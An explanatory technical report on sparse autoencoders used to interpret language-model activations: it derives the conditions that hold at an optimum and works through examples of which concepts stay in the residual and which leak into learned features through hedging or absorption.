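# Which concepts sparse autoencoders leave unrepresented, and what happens to them in the residual

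## What does a sparse autoencoder represent, and what is its residual?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few learned parts drawn from a long list, plus a residual, which is whatever those parts fail to account for. Researchers look at which texts activate a given part and try to infer what information the larger network carries. This is a method in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internals. SAEs are appealing largely because researchers don't have to name the concepts beforehand, so an SAE can reveal properties that no one thought to test for. For the same reason, researchers have no list of the concepts an SAE misses.

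*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), reports a list of 16 million parts for GPT-4 and one of 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet, of which roughly 12 million are live.

### Activations as vectors, concepts as directions

When a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for every token (a word or a piece of one). A vector of n numbers can be treated as an arrow from the origin to a point in n-dimensional space, so we can ask whether particular directions in that space mean anything.

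Concepts often seem to correspond to directions in a model's activation space. In the best-known example, the vector for "king", minus the vector for "man", plus the vector for "woman", is close to the vector for "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) draws on results like this to claim that an activation can be broken into parts that make sense independently of one another, and that each part corresponds to a direction. This is the linear representation hypothesis. It treats an activation as approximately a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, where dᵢ is the direction of concept i and aᵢ measures how strongly that concept is present. Only the way the concepts are combined is linear, and detecting one, such as whether a text is about a dog, may take any amount of nonlinear computation.

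The literature uses "feature" both for properties that the network represents and for the units that an SAE learns. (Shi and colleagues call the learned units "latents" to avoid this ambiguity.) Discussing how well the two match requires separate names. A concept is a property of the input that the network may encode, such as "is about a dog", whether or not any SAE has found it. A feature is one learned unit of an SAE, with one direction and a separate activation for each input. The dictionary is the full set of feature directions, and its width is the number of features. Developers choose the width, so a dictionary of 34 million features is not evidence that the network has 34 million concepts.

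*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) cites growing evidence that many concepts lie along low-dimensional manifolds, such as curves or surfaces in the activation space, rather than single directions. Days of the week, for instance, can lie around a circle. An SAE may then cover the curve with several features, each responding to one part of it, so whether the concept "has a feature" no longer has a simple yes-or-no answer. The theory of optimal dictionaries is easiest to follow for concepts that are single directions, so this report treats "dog" and "labrador" that way.

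### More concepts than dimensions

A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions. If slight overlaps are allowed, the number of available directions grows exponentially with n, as Elhage and colleagues note. These overlaps cause interference, in which a measurement along one direction also picks up a little of every other concept that overlaps with it.

Shi and colleagues give a small example of how a network can represent three concepts in two dimensions. Each concept is assigned a vector of length 1, and the three vectors lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another. If only the first concept is present, at strength 1, measuring the activation along the three vectors gives 1, −½ and −½. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the two false readings, so recovery is exact. If all three concepts are present at equal strength, the vectors cancel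 and the activation is zero, just as if none were present. The arrangement therefore works well for concepts that are rarely present together.

Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks to store five concepts in two numbers and varied how often the concepts occurred. When the concepts occurred often, the network stored only the two most important, in perpendicular directions. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. They called storing more concepts than there are numbers superposition. In 2022 they left open how far the toy result carries over to language models, and Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, still considers it unclear whether superposition accurately describes how real networks store information.

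If a model represents more concepts than its activation space has dimensions, inspecting single neurons will not reveal them. Neither will a method such as principal component analysis, which returns at most one direction per dimension. Finding the concepts requires a dictionary with more entries than the space has dimensions. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) list the assumptions behind such a dictionary in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*: there are far more directions than dimensions, any two directions are nearly perpendicular, and only a few are active on any one input. The task is then to recover the directions, and how active each one is on each input, from the activation vectors alone.

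### The model and its objective

For each activation vector x, the model is

x = Wz + b + e

The columns of W are the feature directions. The vector z holds one number per feature, its activation on this input, and most of these numbers should be zero. The bias b is the same vector for every input. The residual e is the original activation minus the SAE's reconstruction, Wz + b. Researchers often train SAEs on activations from the "residual stream", the running vector that the layers of a language model read from and add to, but the residual e is a different quantity.

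In the version that Dorrell analyses, training looks for the W, z and b that minimise the average, over all inputs, of

‖x − Wz − b‖² + 2λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

subject to z ≥ 0 and to every column of W having length 1. Here m is the width of the dictionary. The first term is the squared length of the residual. The second, the sparsity penalty, is the summed activation of all features, with λ setting its strength; the factor of 2 only tidies the algebra. One would perhaps rather penalise the number of active features, but a count jumps from one whole number to the next, while the sum varies smoothly and is much easier to handle mathematically.

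Without fixed lengths, one could repeatedly double the length of a feature's direction and halve its activation, halving that feature's penalty each time without changing the reconstruction. The condition z ≥ 0 means a feature can add its direction to the reconstruction but never subtract it. Dorrell describes this condition as common rather than essential.

The objective penalises large residuals and high total activation. It has no term for concepts, so a dictionary that keeps both low may or may not match the network's concepts.

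### A dog, a labrador and one feature

Suppose "dog" and "labrador" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and 20% of dog inputs are about labradors. With "dog" along the first axis and "labrador" along the second, an input about neither has the activation (0, 0), a dog of another breed has (1, 0), and a labrador has (1, 1), because a labrador is also a dog. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) calls two concepts parent and child when the child never occurs without the parent. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained toy SAEs on such a pair, with the parent in a quarter of all inputs and the child in 5%.

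If a dictionary has a single feature pointing exactly along "dog", with zero bias and λ = 0.1, the objective on the labrador input is (1 − z)² + 1 + 0.2z. This is smallest at z = 0.9.

| Input | Activation x | z for "dog" | Reconstruction | Residual e | Squared length of e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog of another breed | (1, 0) | 0.9 | (0.9, 0) | (0.1, 0) | 0.01 |
| Labrador | (1, 1) | 0.9 | (0.9, 0) | (0.1, 1) | 1.01 |

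The reconstruction is the same for both animals. Everything that distinguishes the labrador is in the residual, at full strength.

The residual also contains 0.1 of "dog", even though "dog" has a feature. This is due to shrinkage: under a penalty on summed activation, the value of z that minimizes the loss is lower than the true strength by λ. So finding a concept's direction in the residual does not by itself show that the dictionary lacks a feature for it. Shrinkage also means that if a concept occurs alone with strength below λ, the best z is zero, even if a feature matches its direction exactly.

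Adding a second feature along "labrador" would lower the loss on the labrador input from 1.19 to 0.38, but Dorrell shows that an optimal dictionary cannot contain this pair of features.

If the bias isn't fixed at zero, it takes up the average of whatever the features miss. When Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso trained a one-feature SAE on two independent concepts, the feature matched one concept and the bias picked up the other at a strength of 0.2, equal to that concept's frequency. If labradors make up 5% of all inputs and the feature stays fixed on "dog", the best bias contains 0.05 of "labrador". The residual then contains 0.95 of "labrador" on labrador inputs and −0.05 on all others. It averages to zero and shows only how an input differs from the average.

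### Solving for each input, or computing in one pass

The value z = 0.9 came from solving a small minimisation problem for one input. Ideal dictionary learning does this for every input: given the dictionary, it finds the best possible z each time. That is slow. An SAE has an encoder instead, a second set of learned weights that computes z directly, in the standard design as

z = ReLU(Vx + c)

where V is a matrix and c a vector of offsets. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, describe this as giving up some precision for speed, and the amortisation gap of their title is the precision lost. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) puts the loss down to the encoder's simplicity: one linear map and a ReLU are too little to recover a long sparse code from a much shorter vector.

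Suppose the dictionary also has a feature for "wolf", whose direction has a dot product of 0.6 with the direction of "dog". On an input that is purely about a wolf, a measurement along "dog" gives 0.6, so an encoder that measures along each direction and subtracts λ = 0.1 would give "dog" an activation of 0.5. Ideal dictionary learning gives "wolf" 0.9 and "dog" zero, because removing the contribution of "wolf" leaves only 0.06 along "dog", which is less than λ. In general, the best activation for a feature is found by subtracting the contributions of all the other features from the input, measuring what remains along the feature's direction, and subtracting λ, with negative results set to zero. Each activation therefore depends on the others, and an encoder that runs in a single pass has no step that compares them.

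A trained encoder can partly avoid this by measuring along a line perpendicular to "wolf" instead of along "dog" itself. But with many more features than dimensions, no line is perpendicular to all the competing features. Dorrell gives the cases in which the standard encoder reaches the ideal solution. One is a dictionary whose directions are all perpendicular, which limits its width to the number of dimensions. Another is a dictionary in which no two directions have a positive dot product, which allows at most twice that width. SAEs used in practice are usually far wider.

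Still, a simple encoder may be preferable because the larger network's own layers also consist of linear maps and simple nonlinearities, so the network may be unable to use a code that only an iterative solver can extract. Shi and colleagues attribute this argument to the developers of one SAE design, who did not test it. An SAE can miss a concept in an input because its dictionary lacks the direction or because its encoder fails to activate a direction the dictionary contains. Dorrell's theory covers ideal dictionary learning, where only the first kind of failure exists.

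Encoders also differ in how they get most of z to be zero:

- A ReLU encoder sets negative values to zero and relies on the sparsity penalty to push most values down that far.
- A TopK encoder keeps the k largest values on each input and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty.
- A JumpReLU encoder has a learned threshold for each feature and sets everything below it to zero, with a penalty on the number of active features.

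The shrinkage in the dog example belongs to the first design, since neither of the others penalises the size of an activation.

### What can happen to a concept

Once training is over, a concept that the network encodes may have met any of these fates:

- It has its own feature, which fires on dog inputs and on little else.
- It is split: several narrower features, one of them for labradors, do the work of a single "dog" feature.
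- It is absorbed: a "dog" feature exists but stays silent on labradors, because the direction of the "labrador" feature now includes the dog part.
- It is hedged: "labrador" has no feature, and the direction of the "dog" feature tilts towards it.
- It is left in the residual: "labrador" has no feature, and no other feature's direction takes up any of it.

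## What must hold between features and residual at an optimum?

The training objective limits which of these outcomes are possible for a concept. At an optimum, no small change to the dictionary, the bias or the activations lowers the loss. We can therefore consider a small change to each one separately and derive the condition under which it doesn't lower the loss. The resulting equations relate the features to the residual, and they hold for any training data because they assume nothing about the network's concepts.

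The loss is again the average of ‖e‖² + 2λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ). Feature j has direction wⱼ and activation zⱼ, and mean[…] is an average over the training inputs.

### Nudging the bias

Adding a small vector v to the bias turns every residual e into e − v. To first order, which means ignoring terms in the square of v, the average squared length of the residual changes by −2v·mean[e]. If mean[e] were anything but zero, a small v pointing the same way would lower the loss. Therefore

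mean[e] = 0  (1)

The bias carries no penalty, so it supplies for free whatever the residuals have in common.

### Nudging one activation

Now take a single input and raise zⱼ by a small amount t. The residual becomes e − twⱼ. Its squared length falls by 2t(wⱼ·e) to first order, while the penalty rises by 2tλ. If the feature is active on this input, t can be positive or negative, so the gain and the cost must match exactly. If the feature is silent, its activation can only rise, and the rise must not pay:

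wⱼ·e = λ on every input where zⱼ > 0
wⱼ·e ≤ λ on every input where zⱼ = 0  (2)

The sparsity penalty adds λ to the loss for each unit of activation. A feature's activation rises until so little of the residual lies along its direction that raising it further would reduce the reconstruction error by no more than λ per unit.

This is the general form of the shrinkage in the dog example. The residual has a component of size λ along the direction of every active feature, however strong the concept is. With λ = 0.1, a zero bias and only one active feature, a concept of strength 10 loses 1% of its strength and a concept of strength 0.2 loses half.

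When many features fire together, the shortfalls add up. If k perpendicular features are active, the residual has a component of λ along each, so its squared length is at least kλ². With fifty active features and λ = 0.1, that minimum is 0.5, even if the dictionary matches all fifty concepts perfectly. The minimum is lower when the features overlap. For two active features with a dot product of 0.6, like "dog" and "wolf" earlier, it is 1.25λ² rather than 2λ². A large residual is therefore not by itself evidence of missing concepts.

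Relations (1) and (2) together also constrain the residual on inputs where a feature is inactive. If the feature is active on a fraction p of inputs, the residual's projection on its direction is λ on those inputs, so it must average −λp/(1 − p) on the rest. Suppose "dog" is present at strength 1 in a quarter of all inputs, and λ is again 0.1. At the optimum, the residual contains 0.1 of "dog" on dog inputs and −0.033 on all others. The bias contributes 0.033 of "dog" to every reconstruction, so the feature's activation on dog inputs is 0.867, compared with the 0.9 we found with the bias fixed at zero.

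### Nudging a direction

Every direction must keep length 1, so any small change to wⱼ must be perpendicular to it. Let v be any vector perpendicular to wⱼ. Replacing wⱼ with wⱼ + tv, for small t, moves the reconstruction of each input by tzⱼv and leaves the penalty unchanged. To first order in t, the average squared length of the residual changes by −2t(v·mean[zⱼe]). Since t can be positive or negative, v·mean[zⱼe] must be zero at an optimum for every such v, so mean[zⱼe] must be a multiple of wⱼ.

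Its size follows from relation (2). Wherever zⱼ is above zero, wⱼ·e equals λ, so the projection of mean[zⱼe] on wⱼ is λ times the feature's mean activation. And because the residual averages to zero, mean[zⱼe] is the covariance of the residual with the activation, which measures how far the two rise and fall together:

cov(e, zⱼ) = λ · mean[zⱼ] · wⱼ  (3)

At an optimum, only a feature's own shrinkage can remain in the residual and correlate with the feature's activation. If anything else in the residual did, the feature's direction could tilt towards it and reconstruct part of it without increasing the penalty.

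### When a perpendicular concept can stay in the residual

Suppose a concept has no feature and its direction u is perpendicular to wⱼ. Projecting relation (3) onto u gives cov(u·e, zⱼ) = 0. If the concept sits wholly in the residual, then u·e is the concept's strength on the input minus its average strength. So an omitted concept that is perpendicular to a feature must also be uncorrelated with that feature's activation to stay wholly in the residual.

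"Labrador" fails this test. Suppose that, as before, a quarter of inputs are about dogs and 5% are about labradors, and that the only feature points exactly along "dog". The covariance of "labrador" with the feature's activation is then 0.05 × 0.867 − 0.05 × 0.217, or about 0.033, but relation (3) requires it to be zero. Tilting the feature one degree towards "labrador" lowers the loss by about 0.001, from roughly 0.094, even if the activations stay fixed. The one-feature dictionary that left all of "labrador" in the residual was therefore not an optimum.

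By contrast, a concept such as "is written in French" might also lie in a perpendicular direction but be present in 10% of inputs whether or not they are about dogs. Its covariance with the "dog" feature is zero, so tilting the feature toward it would not reduce the reconstruction error, and the concept can stay in the residual.

Zero correlation is a weaker requirement than independence. A concept that appeared mostly at medium activations of the "dog" feature, and rarely at low or high ones, would depend on that feature, but its covariance with the feature could still be zero. Relation (3) would then allow the concept to remain in the residual.

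### The general condition

So far, each nudge has changed a feature's activation on one input. We can also change it on many inputs at once, for example by making the "dog" feature respond a little to French text, to see whether that lowers the loss. Dorrell derives a condition that covers every such pattern of changes.

Let δ be a pattern of activity with one number for each input and an average of zero. (The bias can absorb any constant part.) For small positive t, adding tδ to the activation of feature j reduces the average squared length of the residual by about 2t · mean[δ(wⱼ·e)], so the change improves reconstruction if the residual's component along the feature's direction correlates positively with δ.

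The extra penalty arises because activations cannot be negative. Where the feature is inactive and δ is negative, the new activation would fall below zero. To prevent this, we add the same constant to the feature's activation on all inputs, just enough to raise the lowest of these values to zero, and subtract the constant times wⱼ from the bias. This leaves the reconstruction unchanged but raises the penalty by 2λt times the size of the most negative δ among inputs where the feature is inactive. Inputs where the feature is already active don't require the constant, because a small enough decrease leaves their activations above zero.

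At an optimum the gain cannot exceed the cost:

mean[δ(wⱼ·e)] ≤ −λ × (the lowest value of δ where zⱼ = 0)

The same must hold for the reversed pattern −δ. Putting the two inequalities together gives Dorrell's equation 7, here in the notation used above:

−mean[δ(wⱼ·e)] lies in λ × hull{δ on the inputs where zⱼ = 0}

The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages. If the points are ordinary numbers, it is the interval from the smallest to the largest.

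If the pattern is French text, then δ, after subtracting the average, is 0.9 on French inputs and −0.1 on the rest. The "dog" feature is inactive on many inputs of both kinds, so the hull runs from −0.1 to 0.9, and multiplying by λ = 0.1 gives an interval from −0.01 to 0.09. The sizes of the two endpoints are the increases in the sparsity penalty from two possible changes to the feature. Making it respond to French by one unit adds activation on 10% of inputs, which raises the penalty by 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Making it respond by one unit to everything except French adds activation on 90% of inputs, which raises the penalty by 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The left-hand side is zero because what remains of "dog" in the residual is unrelated to French, so neither change would improve reconstruction enough to offset the added penalty.

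Dorrell notes that a larger penalty loosens the constraint. Doubling λ widens the interval to [−0.02, 0.18] because the penalty on extra activity doubles, so the residual can hold twice as much structure along a feature's direction before encoding it lowers the loss. As λ approaches zero, the interval shrinks to the single point zero, and nothing can remain along any feature's direction.

An exception arises with parent and child concepts. Suppose the pattern is "labrador". There is no labrador whenever the "dog" feature is inactive, so δ is −0.05 on all those inputs and the hull is a single point. A larger λ moves the point but never widens it into an interval, so the condition is an equality at every penalty strength.

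The dictionary with its one feature fixed along "dog" satisfies this equation, even though that direction is not the best one. The left-hand side is −0.05 × 0.1 = −0.005, as required. Equation 7 comes from small changes to the activations alone, and these were already the best ones for the given direction. Because the direction is wrong, the dictionary violates relation (3). Dorrell's derivation excludes this dictionary because he sets the directions to the best ones for any given activations before he varies the activations.

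Several patterns can also be tested together, which is stricter than testing each one separately. Each input is then a point with one coordinate per pattern, and the hull is a region rather than an interval. Suppose French text and computer code never occur together, and we test adding both to the "dog" feature. The silent inputs give three points (neither, French only, code only), so the hull is a triangle. A value near the missing fourth corner would pass the separate tests for French and code, but it would fail the joint test because it lies outside the triangle.

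Choosing a particular pattern for δ gives a more specific rule. Using another feature's activation gives Dorrell's condition on pairs of features, and using a pattern left in the residual gives his condition on missing concepts.

### Where the condition comes from

Equation 7 follows from relations (1) and (2). For each input, let the shortfall be λ − wⱼ·e. By relation (2), the shortfall is never negative and is zero wherever the feature is active. By relation (1), it averages λ. Because δ averages to zero, mean[δ × shortfall] equals −mean[δ(wⱼ·e)]. Dividing each shortfall by their sum gives weights that add up to one and are nonzero only on silent inputs. The left-hand side of equation 7 is therefore λ times a weighted average of δ over the silent inputs, so it lies in λ times the hull.

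Dorrell's own derivation is longer, but it also produces a version of the problem that he needs for very wide dictionaries. It starts from a method in *Convex Sparse Matrix Factorizations* by Bach, Mairal and Ponce (2008). Because a direction's length can be traded against the size of its activations, a penalty on the length can replace the rule that it be 1. One can then solve for the best bias and directions, which leaves a problem in the activations alone. Relation (3) is a rearrangement of the formula for the best directions.

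The next step is to perturb the activations and require that the loss not fall. In *Dictionary Identification*, Gribonval and Schnass (2010) used this kind of local analysis to find when a dictionary and its activations form a local minimum of the summed absolute activation. They required exact reconstruction, so there was no residual to constrain. Dorrell extends the approach to non-negative activations and imperfect reconstruction. He uses Motzkin's 1936 theorem on when a system of linear inequalities has a solution to turn "no pattern lowers the loss" into "suitable weights exist".

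ICML, a major machine-learning conference, lists Dorrell's paper for 2026 but doesn't give its track. The listed abstract is almost entirely about the theory. A fuller version of the paper, whose equation numbers this report uses, adds tests on SAEs trained on GPT-2. The algebra is short enough to check by hand, so the case for the conditions depends little on peer review. Experiments are needed to determine how well the conditions describe trained SAEs.

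### How far the conditions reach

Relations (1) to (3) are necessary for an optimum but not sufficient. Suppose the data contain only two concepts, "dog" in 25% of inputs and "is written in French" in 10%, which occur independently and have perpendicular directions. A dictionary with one feature can align it with either concept and satisfy the relations, leaving the other concept in the residual. But with λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.137 if the feature represents "dog" and 0.206 if it represents "is written in French". So we can use the relations to rule out a dictionary, but not to rank those that remain or, in this example, to predict which concept gets the feature.

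A feature that never fires is another example. Both sides of relation (3) are zero, so it holds even if the feature could be useful elsewhere. Dorrell needs a separate, second-order test to determine whether activating such a feature would lower the loss.

The relations average over the training data, so the SAE need not satisfy them on other text. This limits where they apply, but it also makes them a useful check on whether a dictionary still suits the data.

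The theory also concerns ideal dictionary learning with an L1 penalty, which penalizes summed activation. Relation (2) assumes that we can adjust each activation on each input separately, which a one-pass encoder can't do. *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders* argues that sharing one encoder across all inputs inherently conflicts with finding the best solution for each input.

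Relation (3) also holds in full for a standard ReLU encoder at its own optimum. Multiplying one feature's encoder weights and offset by a factor close to 1 multiplies its activation by the same factor on every input. At an optimum this can't lower the loss, so mean[zⱼ(wⱼ·e)] must equal λ · mean[zⱼ]. The derivation of relation (3) used only this equality from relation (2), so a perpendicular concept correlated with a feature can't stay wholly in the residual of an ordinary SAE either.

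Shifting the feature's offset gives a weaker version of relation (2), in which the projection wⱼ·e must average λ over the inputs where the feature is active. Dorrell's measurements on GPT-2 roughly agree with this. With the standard encoder, the projection need not equal λ on each of these inputs and, more seriously, can exceed λ on inputs where the feature is silent. For example, the "dog" feature can be silent on a dog input whose residual contains far more than λ of "dog".

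A TopK rule changes relation (2) more thoroughly. Because it doesn't penalize activation size, the best activations for the selected features leave no residual along those features' directions. The residual along an unselected feature's direction has no upper limit. A concept can therefore stay in the residual at full strength, even if a feature matches it perfectly, when other features fill all the available slots. The sideways-tilt argument still applies because it needs only a freely trained dictionary and bias, so omitted perpendicular concepts must still be uncorrelated with the features.

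*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) treats each type of encoder as a projection onto its own set of permitted activations, and concludes that each design favours concepts arranged in a particular way. The input-by-input conditions would therefore have to be derived separately for each design, which Dorrell names as future work.

Finally, a trained SAE may not have reached an optimum. Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs from different random starting points on a small transformer that does modular arithmetic. The reconstruction loss levelled off by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). With a TopK encoder, the agreement between the SAEs' learned directions kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and ended at an average best-match cosine of 0.73, or 2.44 times the value for random dictionaries. This long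 rise means that the directions kept moving well after the loss levelled off, so an SAE whose developers stop training at that point may still violate relation (3), even though correcting the violation would barely lower the loss. The imperfect agreement at the end is not itself evidence of incomplete training, since there could be several optima.

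## Which missing concepts can stay in the residual, and which leak into learned features?

Suppose a dictionary has a feature for "dog" but none for "labrador". The missing concept can still change how strongly the "dog" feature activates when a labrador appears, and it can tilt the feature's direction towards "labrador". A missing concept stays wholly in the residual only if neither change would lower the loss. Dorrell's condition on missing concepts covers the change in activation, and the covariance relation covers the change in direction.

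### A limit on alignment

To apply equation 7 to missing concepts, Dorrell splits the residual into perpendicular directions, chosen so that the residual's strengths along them are uncorrelated with one another. (This is a singular value decomposition, which amounts to principal component analysis of the residuals.) Let u be one of these directions, with length 1. Let s be the residual's strength along u on each input, and σ² the variance of s. Dorrell treats each such direction as a missing concept and uses s as the pattern δ. Because s is uncorrelated with the rest of the residual, mean[s(wⱼ·e)] reduces to σ²(wⱼ·u). Dividing by σ² gives his equation 8:

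−wⱼ·u lies in (λ/σ²) × hull{s on the inputs where zⱼ = 0}

Both vectors have length 1, so wⱼ·u is the cosine of the angle between the feature and the missing direction. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The range of s while the feature is inactive therefore limits how close the two directions can be to pointing the same way or opposite ways.

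Suppose French text is again present at strength 1 in 10% of inputs and is the only concept along one of these directions. The hull again runs from −0.1 to 0.9, and σ² is 0.09. With λ = 0.1, the right-hand side runs from −0.11 to 1, so the cosine can be anything from −1 to 0.11.

The upper limit is the point at which the "dog" feature would start to fire on French text. At a cosine of 0.11, the 0.9 of "French" in the residual has a component of 0.1 along "dog", which is exactly λ. (This leaves aside the trace of "dog" that shrinkage puts in the residual.)

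Dorrell concludes that a concept can stay in the residual if it varies widely while each feature is inactive. The range must be wide relative to the concept's variance. If French text had strength 10 instead of 1, its range would be ten times as wide but its variance would be a hundred times as large, so the permitted cosines would shrink to between −0.1 and 0.011. Two random directions in 768 dimensions, the size of an activation in the smallest GPT-2 model, typically have a cosine of about 0.036, either positive or negative. A strong missing concept will therefore often make some unrelated features fire.

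### A strict child

If labradors appear in 5% of all inputs, the hull is again the single point −0.05, because no labradors appear when the "dog" feature is inactive. The variance σ² is 0.0475, so the cosine must equal exactly 0.105. A perpendicular direction, whose cosine is zero, seems to fail this condition at any penalty above zero. Dorrell writes that an optimal dictionary with a "dog" feature is "forced to mop the 'labrador' direction into the 'dog' feature", even if the two concepts are perpendicular.

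The conclusion is right, but equation 8 alone doesn't establish it. The dictionary whose one feature is fixed along "dog" satisfies equation 8, just as it satisfied equation 7. With "dog" in a quarter of inputs and λ = 0.1, the part of "dog" that shrinkage leaves in the residual is correlated with "labrador", so the residual's main direction leans 6.4 degrees towards "dog". This gives a cosine of 0.111, which is also what equation 8 requires when s and σ² are recomputed along that direction.

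The covariance relation rules this dictionary out, because "labrador" is correlated with the feature's activation. The leak therefore starts with the feature's direction.

### A soft hierarchy

Dorrell's other example is "yellow", which reaches full strength only in scenes that also have "daytime" and is otherwise weak. If half of all inputs are daytime scenes, and "yellow" has strength 1 in a fifth of these and 0.2 in a fifth of the night scenes, its average strength is 0.12. While a "daytime" feature is inactive, s therefore runs only from −0.12 to 0.08. The variance of s over all inputs is 0.0896, and with λ = 0.1 the permitted cosines run from −0.09 to 0.13.

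The upper limit is similar to the one for French text. The lower limit is far stricter, which is why Dorrell says that a soft hierarchy fails only if the directions oppose each other. If they do, each yellow daytime scene contains slightly less of "daytime" along the feature's direction, so reconstruction improves if the feature fires less on those scenes. For French text, the penalty discourages this change. An inactive feature can't fire any less, so its response can fall as "French" increases only if its baseline activation is higher everywhere else. "Yellow" is weak at night, so the baseline needs to rise only a little, and the better reconstruction outweighs the added penalty.

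The hull depends on extreme values, so rare inputs can change it a lot. In a large dataset, a single night scene with "yellow" at full strength, such as a taxi under a street lamp, would move the lower limit from −0.09 to −0.98.

### How far "dog" tilts towards "labrador"

For a strict child, "mopping up" could mean anything from a slight tilt of the learned feature towards the child to a complete takeover by it. To see which happens, we can use an autoencoder with one feature, zero bias and a negligible penalty. As before, 20% of dog inputs are labradors, at (1, 1), and the other 80% are at (1, 0). Inputs without dogs are at the origin, where the feature is inactive and the error is zero.

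Let the feature's direction be (cos θ, sin θ), so that θ is its tilt away from "dog". The best reconstruction of each input is its projection onto this direction. The squared error is then sin²θ for other breeds and 2 − (cos θ + sin θ)², or 1 − sin 2θ, for labradors. The average over dog inputs is

0.8 sin²θ + 0.2(1 − sin 2θ)

which is smallest where tan 2θ = 0.5, at a tilt of 13.3 degrees. The average squared error falls from 0.200 to 0.153.

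| Input | Activation z | Reconstruction | Residual | Squared error without tilt | Squared error with tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other breed (80%) | 0.97 | (0.95, 0.22) | (0.05, −0.22) | 0 | 0.053 |
| Labrador (20%) | 1.20 | (1.17, 0.28) | (−0.17, 0.72) | 1 | 0.553 |

Other breeds were reconstructed perfectly before the tilt, and they now have an error. The labrador's residual still has length 0.74.

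The reconstruction now contains 0.28 of "labrador" when the dog is a labrador, but it also contains 0.22 when the dog is a poodle. In the residual, the difference between the two dogs along "labrador" has only fallen from 1 to 0.95. The feature includes an average amount of "labrador" for all dogs, and nearly all the information that distinguishes breeds is still in the residual.

The feature's activation is 24% higher on labradors, so it gives some information about the breed. In this noiseless example, a threshold between 0.97 and 1.20 would identify them. But if the strength of "dog" varies, a poodle with a "dog" strength of 1.24 produces the same activation as an ordinary labrador. "Mopping up" therefore contaminates the parent feature without representing the child, and an SAE with a "dog" feature can still leave some of "labrador" in its residual.

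The tilt is larger when the child is more common. If labradors are a share q of dog inputs, the best tilt θ satisfies tan 2θ = 2q/(1 − q), which gives 32 degrees when half of all dogs are labradors and 0.6 degrees when 1% are. Many rare children can together cause a larger tilt than each would alone. If every dog belongs to one of a hundred equally common breeds, with perpendicular directions of length 1, the best feature reconstructs each dog as "dog" plus 0.01 of every breed. Its direction tilts 5.7 degrees towards the average of the breeds, but hardly at all towards any single one.

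A closed-form solution in an earlier post by Chanin and colleagues confirms the 13.3-degree tilt. They write the direction as a mix of α parts parent and 1 − α parts child, and derive a quadratic equation for the best α from how often the parent appears alone and how often it appears with the child. When those frequencies are 80% and 20%, α is 0.81, so the child's component is 0.24 times the parent's, which gives the same tilt. The direction has no child component only if the child never occurs.

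### Feature hedging in toy SAEs

Chanin and colleagues call this leakage "feature hedging", and they found it in trained SAEs with ordinary encoders. Their simplest toy model has two concepts of strength 1, with perpendicular directions in 50 dimensions, and an SAE with one feature. The main concept occurs in 25% of inputs.

When the other concept was a strict child, present in a fifth of the inputs that contained the parent, the child's component in the feature's direction was about a quarter of the parent's. This matches the algebra: with a free bias and a negligible penalty, the best tilt rises from 13.3 to 14.1 degrees, which gives a ratio of 0.25. The encoder tilted by about the same amount as the dictionary direction, so the feature also fired more strongly when the child was present.

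Raising the sparsity penalty didn't remove the tilt. A child never appears without its parent, so an encoder that responds to the child doesn't make the feature fire on any additional inputs.

Chanin and colleagues then let the other concept occur without the main one. It was present in 20% of inputs with the main concept and 10% of inputs without it. They report that the feature tilted towards the other concept at a penalty coefficient of 0.001, but that the SAE learned the correct direction at 0.1. Their explanation is that a tilted feature also fires on inputs that contain only the other concept, and a strong enough penalty prevents this.

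That can't be the whole explanation, because the dictionary direction can tilt without any change in activation. Suppose the feature fires equally strongly whenever the main concept is present, and never otherwise. Its best direction then includes the other concept at 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 times the strength of the main one, regardless of the penalty. Stopping the feature from firing on the other concept alone should therefore reduce the tilt but not eliminate it. Either the toy SAE had not quite reached an optimum or a small tilt remained.

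When the two rates were reversed, so that the other concept was less common with the main one than without it, the feature's direction gained a negative component of the other concept. A stronger penalty again made no difference, because a negative component in the encoder never makes a feature fire more. Adding such a feature's direction to a model's activations to promote one concept would also suppress another.

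All of these cases result from the SAE having too few features. With two features, it recovered both concepts exactly when they were positively or negatively correlated, even at the low penalty. But when the concepts form a strict hierarchy, adding a second feature leads to absorption instead.

*Broken Latents*, a post on toy models similar to those in *Feature Hedging*, tests the effect of a missing parent, which *Feature Hedging* does not. It trained an SAE with five features on twenty concepts. The SAE was "tied", meaning that its encoder and dictionary used the same directions. When all the concepts were independent, the SAE recovered five of them perfectly, and the other fifteen did not affect the features' directions. When one of the missing concepts was instead a parent of two that had features, both features took in part of it. In the dog example, a dictionary with "labrador" but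 not "dog" would have a "labrador" feature that tilts towards "dog".

### Why the reconstruction error favours a mixture

Squared error penalizes one large miss more than several small ones. In the worked example, the tilt lowers the squared error by 0.447 on each labrador and raises it by 0.053 on each dog of another breed. Even with four other dogs for every labrador, the total reduction is about twice the total increase.

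Without the squaring, the tilt would increase the loss, because the average length of the residual over dog inputs is 0.20 for a feature exactly along "dog" and 0.33 for the tilted one. Chanin and colleagues used this difference to design "snap loss", which trains an SAE on squared error first and then switches to the unsquared length. Snap loss removed hedging from their one-feature toy models with strict children, positive correlation and negative correlation.

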